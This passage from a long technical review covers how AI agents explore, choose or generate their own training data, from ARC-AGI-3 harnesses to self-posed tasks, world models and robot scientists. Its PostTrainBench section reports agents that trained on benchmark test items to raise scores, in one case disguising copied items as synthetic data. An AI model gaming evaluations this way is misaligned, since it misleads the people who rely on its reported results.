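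People also had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for each game they finished, however many actions it took, and had about 20 minutes per game, so pressing a key to see what happened was easier than thinking it through first. Astra's computation cost about $315 per game in the run in which it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, while testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

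### What the harness keeps

Both harnesses show Astra the same games and allow the same actions, but they differ in what the model still has available when it chooses its next action.

A reasoning model reasons at length in private before it gives a short visible reply, and the standard harness keeps only the reply. The prompt tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes, but any plan it doesn't write down is lost after one action. In July, OpenAI also reported that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history had room for about 42 screens, while some levels require 50 or so actions.

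The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces older material with a summary (compaction). It adds no hints about the games.

OpenAI had argued for both changes before GPT-6 came out. On the public games, the changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again before every action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score.

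*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's results of 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra, using the adapter, became the first model to reach 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
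| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results table. The table does not list the harness used, but its figures for the other models released since September match those models' scores with the adapter.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* interprets Astra's high score as a product of the harness. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

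The opposite reading is that the model already had the ability and the standard harness hid it. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, and it matches the way OpenAI trains and deploys its models. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their plans between moves, while the standard harness erased the model's plans after each one. By that standard, the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

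The table does not fully support either reading. Keeping the reasoning added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 49 points in the standard harness and about 62 with the reasoning kept, even though Astra faced a harder set of games. The harness alone cannot explain Astra's result, because Sol scored 38.3% with a similar one. But Astra's 37-point gain from keeping the reasoning is too large to treat as a technical detail, and the choice of harness also changes which of the November models ranks first.

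ARC Prize defends the standard harness by noting that it provides all the information a model needs to solve each game. The model only has to decide what to write down, which is arguably part of exploring, because an experiment is of little use if the model doesn't record the result. Astra's scores in the standard harness partly support this view. It scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort but 35.2% with none, possibly because without private reasoning it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain why the score was higher without reasoning.

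The adapter score is the more useful of the two for predicting what a deployed agent can do, provided the agent's harness also keeps its reasoning. Even with the same model, an agent that loses its reasoning between steps may explore far less effectively, so a safety test that uses a weaker harness than the deployed product can underestimate what the product can find out.

### Hypotheses written as programs

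*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness that does more than preserve a model's memory. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program.

The model first infers what the coloured cells represent, such as a wall, a door or a piece that the player controls. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, and checks the program against the moves it has already made. For example, if pressing a key moved a square one cell to the right, the first version of the program might predict that the key always does this. If an earlier press next to a wall moved nothing, that prediction is wrong and the model has to add a rule about walls. Once the program reproduces the results of all the earlier moves, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence, then play that sequence in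 the real game.

Simulating moves saves actions because only real moves count against the score. It also lets the model reuse old observations. A new hypothesis has to agree with the results of every earlier move, much as the remaining rules in selective sampling have to fit every label so far, so the model can reject a wrong hypothesis without making another real move.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% using only retained reasoning and compaction. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Schema does not change the models' weights.

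Two features of the test inflate these scores. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher of the two results. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and anyone can study them while designing a harness. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show why it won't accept public-set results as a measure of progress.

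*ARC-AGI-3* shows how badly a specialised harness can transfer. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation then tried it on other games. On a variant of one unfamiliar game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. A strong result on a few games may therefore depend on whether the harness's designers anticipated the kind of rule those games use.

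The ARC Prize competition avoids this problem by scoring entries on games that competitors have never seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It ran an open model on a single graphics card, with no internet access and nine hours to play all the games. The agent tests a hypothesis with a short batch of actions, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed or rejected. The files survive when the model's context fills up, so they perform some of the functions that the adapter performs for Astra.

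No component of Frieder's agent was trained specifically to decide which action would be most informative. The agent chooses actions using the language model's general ability to form and test hypotheses. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices, not to any single one. The final winner, from the company Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

Astra also writes programs when its harness lets it run code. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Even in the standard harness, it kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the coordinates of controls and the next steps of its plan.

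These agents learn the rules of a game without changing the underlying model, so their discoveries are lost when the files are deleted, unless a developer has used the record for further training.

### Deterministic games with fixed goals

As ARC Prize acknowledges, the main limit of its benchmark is that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. Because the same action in the same state always has the same result, one try is enough to learn what a key does in a given situation, and one failed prediction is enough to refute a program.

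The gambler with two slot machines can't be this certain, because one loss is little evidence of how often a machine pays. An agent that treats one observation as proof would do well in these games but badly on a noisy bandit. The games also contain nothing like the television that traps a curious agent. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show how a model would divide its effort between repeating an unreliable experiment and trying a new one.

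The agent has to work out the goal of each game, but the designer has already chosen that goal, and the game signals when the agent reaches it. An agent told to make someone's email less of a burden gets no such signal, so it could explore efficiently while pursuing the wrong goal. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a successor in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

Mistakes also do little harm in these games. Many have an undo key, and human testers could restart a level as often as they liked, so trying an unknown control is nearly always worth using an action. The same habit is dangerous in a real mailbox, where an agent that presses an unfamiliar button to see what it does may delete ten years of email.

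## Training runs on data that models selected or produced

The agents that explored the ARC-AGI-3 games did not change the underlying model. To improve the model itself, a developer has to train it on the data it found. Extra training tends to help whatever the data are, so to learn whether the choice of data helped, the developer also has to compare the result with a model trained for just as long on other data.

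Researchers have given models different amounts of freedom to select or produce training data. In the runs with the least freedom, a model only scores text that people have already collected. In others, it writes its own practice problems or gathers experience in a game or a computer terminal. In the runs with the most freedom, an agent receives a goal and finds the datasets itself.

### Scoring web text

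*There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, which has archived web pages since 2007, now holds about 10 petabytes and supplied about 60% of GPT-3's training data. Much of the web is spam or junk, so developers filter it before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a contest in filtering training text. Every entrant starts from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text (a token is a word or part of one) and trains a model of a set size with a set recipe, so only the choice of text differs. The best filter they found was a very simple classifier. They trained it to distinguish examples of good text from a similar number of random web pages. The good examples came from a collection of instructions with answers and a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The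 classifier then scored every page by how closely it resembled the good examples, and they trained on the top tenth.

A billion-parameter model trained on this tenth scored 30.2 on a set of language tasks, compared with 27.5 for one trained on the same amount of text without this step. Selecting pages by asking a language model whether each was useful gave 28.6. The filters that agreed best with people's judgements of individual pages did not produce the best models, so those judgements are a poor guide to choosing training data.

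A fixed score ignores what the model already knows. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, proposed a score called RHO-LOSS that changes during training. They first train a small reference model on separate data. At each step, the main model looks at 320 examples and trains only on the 32 where its own loss, or prediction error, exceeds the reference model's by the most. These made-up numbers show what the subtraction does:

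| Text | Loss of main model | Loss of reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proverb the model knows by heart | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Random characters | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| A clear explanation of a new topic | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Selecting the data with the highest loss would favor random characters, which no model can learn to predict. Subtracting the reference model's loss filters them out, much as rewarding learning progress steers a curious agent away from a noisy television.

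On a large set of clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabelled, RHO-LOSS matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps. However, the step count understates the computation RHO-LOSS uses, because each step examines ten times as many examples as the model trains on. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) compared RHO-LOSS with ordinary training for pretraining language models, using equal computation, and found no advantage.

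A selector can also decide how much text to take from each source. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) train a small model on a mixture of sources such as Wikipedia, code and general web pages. The program raises a source's weight whenever the small model's loss on it is well above a reference model's. A model about 30 times larger then trains on the resulting mixture. On the Pile, a collection of 22 sources, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, and the large model needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture.

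The Pile's makers chose the default mixture weights by judgement, so the default may be easy to beat. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several mixing methods with a simple baseline, an equal share from every source. None of the existing methods consistently beat equal shares. The paper's own method beat them on all six datasets tested, but by a small margin.

The resources spent on selection matter as much here as in labelling campaigns. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2025) studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. When the budget included the computation used for selection, the most sophisticated methods were almost never the best use of it, and methods that need less computation, such as matching words, did better. Scoring examples by a model's loss was worth the computation only when the model being trained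 was at least five times the size of the model doing the scoring. For methods that calculate how each example would change the model, it had to be at least ten times the size.

Selecting data appears to help much more when the pool contains a lot of bad text. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to weight each text by how much training on it reduces a model's loss on held-out text. Filtering the Pile this way cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by about 47%. The reduction was much smaller on C4, a set of web pages that people had already cleaned.

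In all of these experiments, people chose the pool of data and defined what counted as good, using examples, a reference set or held-out text. The selector could only filter existing pages and had no way to obtain pages that hadn't been written.

### Practice problems that a model writes itself

After pretraining, developers train a model to carry out tasks, a stage called post-training. Hall points out that there is no public stock of tasks comparable to the public stock of text. One response is to have the model write the tasks.

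Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model as both writer and solver. Apart from its instructions, the only example it starts with is a trivial program that returns whatever it receives. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new one, consisting of a short Python program and an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. It discards any program that crashes or gives different outputs on repeated runs.
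3. The model tries to solve the task several times.
4. The interpreter checks the answers.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model, which earns a reward as solver for correct answers and as writer for tasks of a suitable difficulty.

Suppose the program counts the vowels in a word, so the input "banana" gives the output 3. In one kind of task, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input, and the interpreter accepts any word with three vowels. In the third, it sees only some input-output pairs and has to write the program, which the interpreter then tests on other pairs.

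R-Zero, a system by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), splits the roles between two copies of a model. The Challenger writes maths problems and the Solver answers each one several times. The two systems reward problem-writing differently:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero | Spread of results, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
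| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Problems at the extremes don't help the solver learn, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is better than the others. The last column measures how much the attempts differ, where p is the share that succeed. Both this measure and R-Zero's reward peak when p is one half. Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver completes only occasionally, which pushes the writer towards harder ones.

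Absolute Zero checks answers with Python, whereas R-Zero has no outside check and treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. R-Zero then trains the Solver only on problems where between three and seven of ten answers agreed. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked these majority answers against those of GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that the share that were right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The Solver was therefore learning from a larger share of wrong answers as the problems got harder.

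A vote also cannot distinguish a hard problem from a badly worded one, a weakness it shares with uncertainty sampling. If a problem has two reasonable readings, the answers may split evenly between them, and the Challenger then earns the full reward.

Even so, the Solver, which began as a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, raised its average score on maths tests from 42.6 to 48.1 after one round and to 49.1 after three. When an untrained Challenger wrote the problems, the Solver reached only 44.4, so most of the gain depended on training the Challenger.

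Absolute Zero provides contrary evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model to solve problems but not to write them, its results fell only modestly. The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on maths and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which shows that a model can improve without anyone supplying problems, provided something can mark its answers. The model also scored 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems, but the models differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that self-posed tasks are better than human ones.

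In the Absolute Zero loop, people chose an interpreter to check the model's answers, and that choice also fixed the subject. The model can invent any program, but it cannot set itself a question about the causes of the First World War, because the interpreter could not check the answer.

### Gathering experience to train on

A model in an environment can check its predictions against what happens next, so it doesn't need a separate checker. Several groups have used this to train world models, which predict the result of an action.

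*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses a text game in which a player can water a seed to grow a plant, feed the plant to a small herbivore to make it grow, and give two grown plants to a large herbivore. One language model predicts what each action will do. A second writes hypotheses about the rules, and a program tends to keep those that make the first model's predictions more accurate. A small agent collects the evidence and is rewarded for actions whose results the first model considered unlikely. The hypotheses go into the first model's prompt, so its weights stay the same in the main experiment.

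Levy and colleagues ran the loop for 400 rounds, with 150 new observations in each, and repeated the experiment eight times. They compared curious agents to agents that acted randomly and to a script that collected events in the same proportions as the test. In the table, a score of 0 means the predictions were no better than those made without hypotheses, and 1 means perfect prediction throughout.

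| How the agent chose actions | Moving around | Growing a plant | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| By a script matched to the test | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Seeking prediction errors | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Seeking learning progress | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.08 |

The agent that sought prediction errors did much better than random actions on the rare events. The agent that sought learning progress, supposedly a more robust reward, did worse than random actions. It spent nearly all its time moving around, so the hypotheses explained only movement. These results depend on the game, which has no source of unpredictable noise, such as a television showing static. Its interesting events also take longer sentences to describe, which makes them harder for a language model to predict, so seeking errors led the agent to them. Levy and colleagues do not expect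 this pattern to hold in more complex environments.

The comparison with random actions is also less equal than it looks, because the curious agents first practised on 3,600 observations, although each method passed only 150 per round to the model that wrote the hypotheses. If every action were a paid experiment, the curious agents would have cost 24 times as much as the random ones.

Levy and colleagues also fine-tuned the predictor on the observations that the error-seeking agent had collected. The correct result was then always among its top three predictions. When they changed the wording of the game, the correct result was in the top three in only 7% of cases for growing a plant and 67% for a large herbivore, while the hypotheses did not help with either. They did not compare this with fine-tuning on randomly collected observations, so the perfect score cannot be attributed to the agent's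 choices.

*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) did include such a control. Its 1.3-billion-parameter world model predicts Minecraft video from a player's key presses and mouse movements. The model first learned from recordings of people looking for caves. Then a second model, the adversary, played the game and earned a reward when the predicted video differed from the real one. The world model trained on half human recordings and half stored examples of the adversary's most revealing play.

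The store ranks each recording by the size of the prediction error and by whether that error is shrinking. Recordings that the model already predicts well rank lower, while those on which it makes no progress stay near the top. This is nearly the opposite of rewarding learning progress, and the store would keep replaying unpredictable static if there were any. PROWL therefore penalises the adversary when its behaviour moves too far from that of a model trained to play like a person.

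The control used the same procedure and amount of training, but an ordinary copy of the human-like player gathered the recordings. Güzel and colleagues tested all versions on 300 clips of people doing three other tasks, such as building a waterfall. The table gives the error in predicted motion, where lower is better.

| Training data | All clips | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings only | 28.2 | 37.1 |
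| Plus ordinary play | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| Plus play that seeks errors | 24.6 | 29.4 |

About 70% of the total improvement came from further training with ordinary play, and the rest came from looking for mistakes. Without the control, the adversary could easily have been credited with all of it. On harder clips, the adversary's advantage over ordinary play rises from 4% to 7% for motion but shrinks from 2.5% to 1.6% for the error in a compressed version of the frames. Güzel and colleagues' statement that the advantage grows on harder clips therefore holds for only one of these two measures.

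Targeted play helped more in the situations it was meant to find. On failures that other adversaries had discovered, one version of PROWL cut the motion error by 8.9% compared with the control. On 27 action combinations absent from both the human recordings and the control's play, another version cut it by 9.1%. Adversaries partly determined what these tests covered. Güzel and colleagues ran each of six settings only once and reported different settings for different tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

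With a weak penalty for unusual behaviour, the adversary learned to swing the camera around at about twice the normal speed. This reliably produced large errors, which were real because the game itself supplied the correct video. But training on them caused visual artefacts instead of better predictions, and this version of the adversary contributed no examples of the 27 new combinations.

The published runs cover a single game, but Odyssey, the company where most of the team works, has wider ambitions for the method. *Introducing PROWL* (Hawke, 2026) suggests extending it to physics simulators and robots, and describes a loop in which a better world model forces the agent to find harder failures, which in turn improve the model.

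Induction Labs applied a similar idea to the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the company trained a world model of a terminal on experience a model had discovered for itself, with no human-supervised data at that stage. The method reached up to five times more diverse states, and the trained model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out terminal benchmark.

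Beating a general-purpose model at predicting terminals shows that the training worked, but not that choosing what to explore helped. A comparison like PROWL's can test that by training an identical model for just as long on commands chosen without a curiosity reward. Diversity alone is also weak evidence that data is useful, because an agent could reach many different states by creating files with random names.

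Ordinary experience may already contain much of the training signal that agents need. When an agent works in a terminal, standard reinforcement learning largely ignores the terminal's responses to its commands. *ECHO* trains agents to predict those responses as they do their usual tasks, so it needs no extra runs or special exploration. It would be a demanding baseline for testing claims that a system explores better.

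People chose the environment in each of these projects, which limited what the agent could encounter. They also wrote the reward that defined an interesting discovery. The spinning camera shows that a small change to that reward can determine whether the data are useful.

### Agents that assemble a training set

In the design that gives agents the most freedom, people set a goal and let the agent decide what data to use. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model (one that has only been pretrained), a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. They supplied no training data or starter code. The agents could use any data except the benchmark's test items, and could not swap in another model.

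In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to write short Python functions. Opus searched the web for a suitable dataset, wrote a filter to remove test items, and started training on 203,178 examples. Its biggest mistake was choosing more data than it had time to use, and the training run timed out after almost six hours with 38% done. Opus then cut the set to 20,000 examples, and Gemma scored 28.7% on the test. With 30,000 examples, Gemma scored 37.3%.

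The best agent overall, Claude Opus 4.6, produced models with an average score of 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the base models. The 7.5 understates what the base models can do, because they often give the right answer in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they averaged 18.1.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
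|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Most of Opus 4.6's lead over prompting comes from function calling. On four of the other six benchmarks, the models it trained scored lower, sometimes only slightly, than untrained models prompted with examples. Agents could beat the official versions of models on narrow targets. For example, an agent-trained Gemma-3-4B scored 89% on function calling, against 67% for the official version, but its makers had trained the official version for many purposes at once.

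Rank and colleagues did not compare the agents' datasets with random or standard ones, so the scores measure post-training as a whole, not the choice of data alone. They report that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The agents spent their effort on preparing data and adjusting settings. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and their successors probably do better.

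Some agents chose the test itself as training data. A language model acting as judge audited the runs and raised 23 flags for contamination, spread over five agents. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so contamination that the judge detected does not inflate the averages. It took several forms:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code that the aim was to overfit.
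- Opus 4.6 copied test items into its scripts as supposedly synthetic examples, and once renamed the functions in them while keeping the logic.
- Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria of a health benchmark and wrote training examples to match.
- Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the Python test, which is easy to do by accident.

The second case is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. In another, the dataset's labelling was misleading, because the function-calling benchmark's test items are posted online under the name "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often took them for training data. Opus 4.6 was the best agent and had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with none. Although test items are the most useful data for raising a test score, an agent evidently can be good at finding useful data without cheating.

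Test items are difficult to filter out of training data, and Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering fine-tuning data also often fails to remove an unwanted behaviour from the trained model.

Other projects leave agents less choice than their descriptions suggest. *BAITBENCH* (2026) contrasts PostTrainBench with autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project in which an agent improves a small model's pretraining but people supply the script that prepares the data. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained OpenAI's smaller Luna model after a brief prompt. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, then explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted it and run the job. Liu estimated that this would have taken two researchers about two extra weeks, though the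 work saved was mostly engineering.

In PostTrainBench, the agent only has to raise a score that people chose, so it has no reason to consider what else the model should learn.

### Experience and the risk of narrowing

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems will come to learn mainly from data they generate themselves. They say that the best human text is running out and that imitation cannot take a system beyond what people already know. In their view, learning from experience avoids both limits, because a system generates more data as it acts and can discover more as it becomes more capable.

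Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. For less formal goals, they propose rewards based on measurements of the world. A system told to improve its user's fitness might combine heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

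A system that chooses its own data may drift towards subjects where it can check its answers. AlphaProof and Absolute Zero both work in areas where a program can check every answer. R-Zero has no such program, and its training answers got worse from round to round. Measurements of the world allow answers to be checked in more subjects, but a reward based on accurate measurements can still fail to serve its purpose. The adversary in PROWL was rewarded for the difference between predicted and real video, which was measured accurately, and it increased that difference by spinning the camera. A fitness system could similarly learn to raise step counts without improving fitness.

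A second objection is that such a system keeps training on what it has already learned. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

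When models train on the output of other models, rare topics disappear first. If one message in a thousand is about a boundary dispute, a random sample of a thousand messages has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on a sample with none will not write about boundary disputes, and neither will any model trained on its output.

Model collapse depends on discarding the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding earlier data at each generation with keeping it and adding the new data. In a simple linear model, discarding it makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the nth generation makes up only 1/n of the total and adds error in proportion to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its original value, however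 many generations there are. The paper reports the same pattern in language models. PROWL applies this approach by drawing half its training data from human recordings.

These experiments also used output that nobody had checked, whereas running code in a Python interpreter or playing a game adds information that the model did not have. Repeatedly selecting correct answers for training carries a different risk, that the model stops trying unusual approaches. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it always solves A and never B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 50%, but the original model would almost certainly have solved both problems if given 200 attempts at each.

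Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems that several models could solve. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original versions overtook them when both had many. People had chosen the training problems, so self-posed tasks did not cause the narrowing, though it would also occur in a loop such as R-Zero. In *ProRL*, however, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts.

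Data that models choose themselves can also be broader than human data, as with the 27 new combinations of actions in PROWL. The weakest penalty for unusual behaviour produced none of these combinations, a moderate one produced the most, and the strictest produced fewer.

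## Systems that choose scientific questions and experiments

In scientific research, one answer can take a day of laboratory time and nobody knows it beforehand, whereas a Python interpreter or a video game responds to a model's queries almost at once and its makers already know how it works.

A research system can choose the question, such as whether the amino acid arginine changes how well yeast tolerates caffeine. It can also choose the next experiment, such as how much arginine and caffeine to add to each culture and what to use as a control. These abilities are separate, so a program may plan excellent experiments but need a biologist to supply the question, or produce good questions that it can't test.

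Many research systems work in a closed loop. A model of the subject makes predictions, a program uses them to propose an experiment, a robot or simulation carries it out, and the program updates the model with the results before proposing the next one. A system that never uses its results to choose what to do next is working through a fixed list.

### Robot scientists

Ross King's robot scientist chose which yeast mutants to grow. In Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, King recalls that the 2004 prototype automated each step of the scientific method separately, but not the whole cycle, and discovered nothing new.

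Adam, built in 2009, ran full cycles of research on yeast metabolism, forming hypotheses and confirming new findings by experiment. King's group then checked those findings by hand. Adam chose its hypotheses and experiments, but people had chosen the field by giving it knowledge of what yeast genes do.

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has now added language models to a later robot, Eve. The university's announcement, by Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, quotes a researcher who says that the system could identify promising biological questions. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how it does so:

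1. A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, such as a group of mutants that tolerate lithium poorly.
2. A regression links these patterns to amino acid levels measured in thousands of mutants. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, for example that mutants with little arginine tolerate lithium poorly, so extra arginine should help.
3. For each amino acid, the program picks the hypothesis with the strongest link.
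4. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, writes several plans for a test. A second GPT-4o agent picks the best plan and a third turns it into instructions for the robots.
5. The robots grow the yeast for 20 hours, then measure its growth and chemical contents.

The research questions therefore came from pattern mining and regression, and the language model designed only the experiments. People had chosen in advance the organism, the sources of facts, the form of the hypotheses and the stock of compounds. They also checked every plan for safety, prepared solutions and sometimes carried plates between machines.

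| Compound added | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Unclear |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Unclear |
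| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | Unclear |

Three of the six clear effects went in the predicted direction, the number expected by chance. Only arginine and caffeine both had the predicted effect and accumulated in the yeast, as the hypothesis required. Some of the failed predictions still produced useful findings, such as lysine's protection against concentrated sugar.

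Each experiment included a control, an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the trait. In the first seven experiments, the control had a statistically significant effect every time, and the compound under test did five times. Such effects seem to be common, so finding several is weak evidence that the system picks good questions. Testing some randomly chosen pairs of compounds would have given a fairer comparison.

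Only the aminoadipate hypothesis came from the system's own results. A regression on data from an earlier experiment ranked compounds by how well they predicted growth under formic acid, and the program chose the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. The last hypothesis in the table needed no new experiment because proline had been a control in the aminoadipate test, so the result was already in the database. The other seven came from the original list.

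Brunnsåker and colleagues say that a larger version of the system will have to choose hypotheses by how much information each run would provide. The current rule favours the strongest association in old data, and testing that association may give the least surprising result. King still expects people to set research priorities, according to Wik.

### Quantum calculations as the oracle

In materials science, the oracle is often a calculation. To simulate moving atoms, a program needs the forces between them. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, can calculate these forces but takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore train an interatomic potential, a model that learns from DFT results to predict the forces much faster.

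Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, review more than seventy studies, many of which let a program choose which arrangements of atoms to calculate with density functional theory (DFT). People choose the material and property to study, so the program selects experiments but not questions.

In one common design, a simulation runs on the current potential until it reaches an arrangement for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The simulation then pauses for a DFT calculation, the program updates the potential, and the simulation continues. Some programs detect unfamiliar arrangements with an "extrapolation grade", roughly the factor by which an arrangement would enlarge the volume that the training data span. A grade above 1 means the model is extrapolating, and above about 10 its prediction is too unreliable to use even temporarily.

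For potentials that cover a single material, choosing which calculations to run often reduces their number about tenfold. Some simple systems need fewer than 100. In one study, 814 calculations were enough for a model of liquid water, several kinds of ice and the surface between water and air.

These savings look much larger than the small accuracy gains on standard photographs, probably in part because of the nature of simulations. Successive steps of a simulation are almost identical, so labelling them all would mostly repeat the same information, while the rare events that matter, such as an atom jumping to a new site, may hardly appear. DFT also produces consistent labels, whereas human annotators can get tired or change their minds.

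The choice of baseline may explain another part. Chepkasov and colleagues say the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random or varied sample. Keeping only every thousandth step of a simulation would avoid much of the repetition. The uncertainty estimates are also often least reliable where they matter most. In several recent comparisons, disagreement within a committee of models was only weakly related to the true error.

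Pretrained potentials, which are trained on tens of millions of atomic arrangements, do less well at surfaces, at defects and partway through a chemical reaction. Many researchers now use active learning to choose the extra data needed for those cases. Active learning is not always necessary, though, because a laboratory can also fine-tune a pretrained potential on a dataset that someone else has assembled.

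### Whether language models use the results

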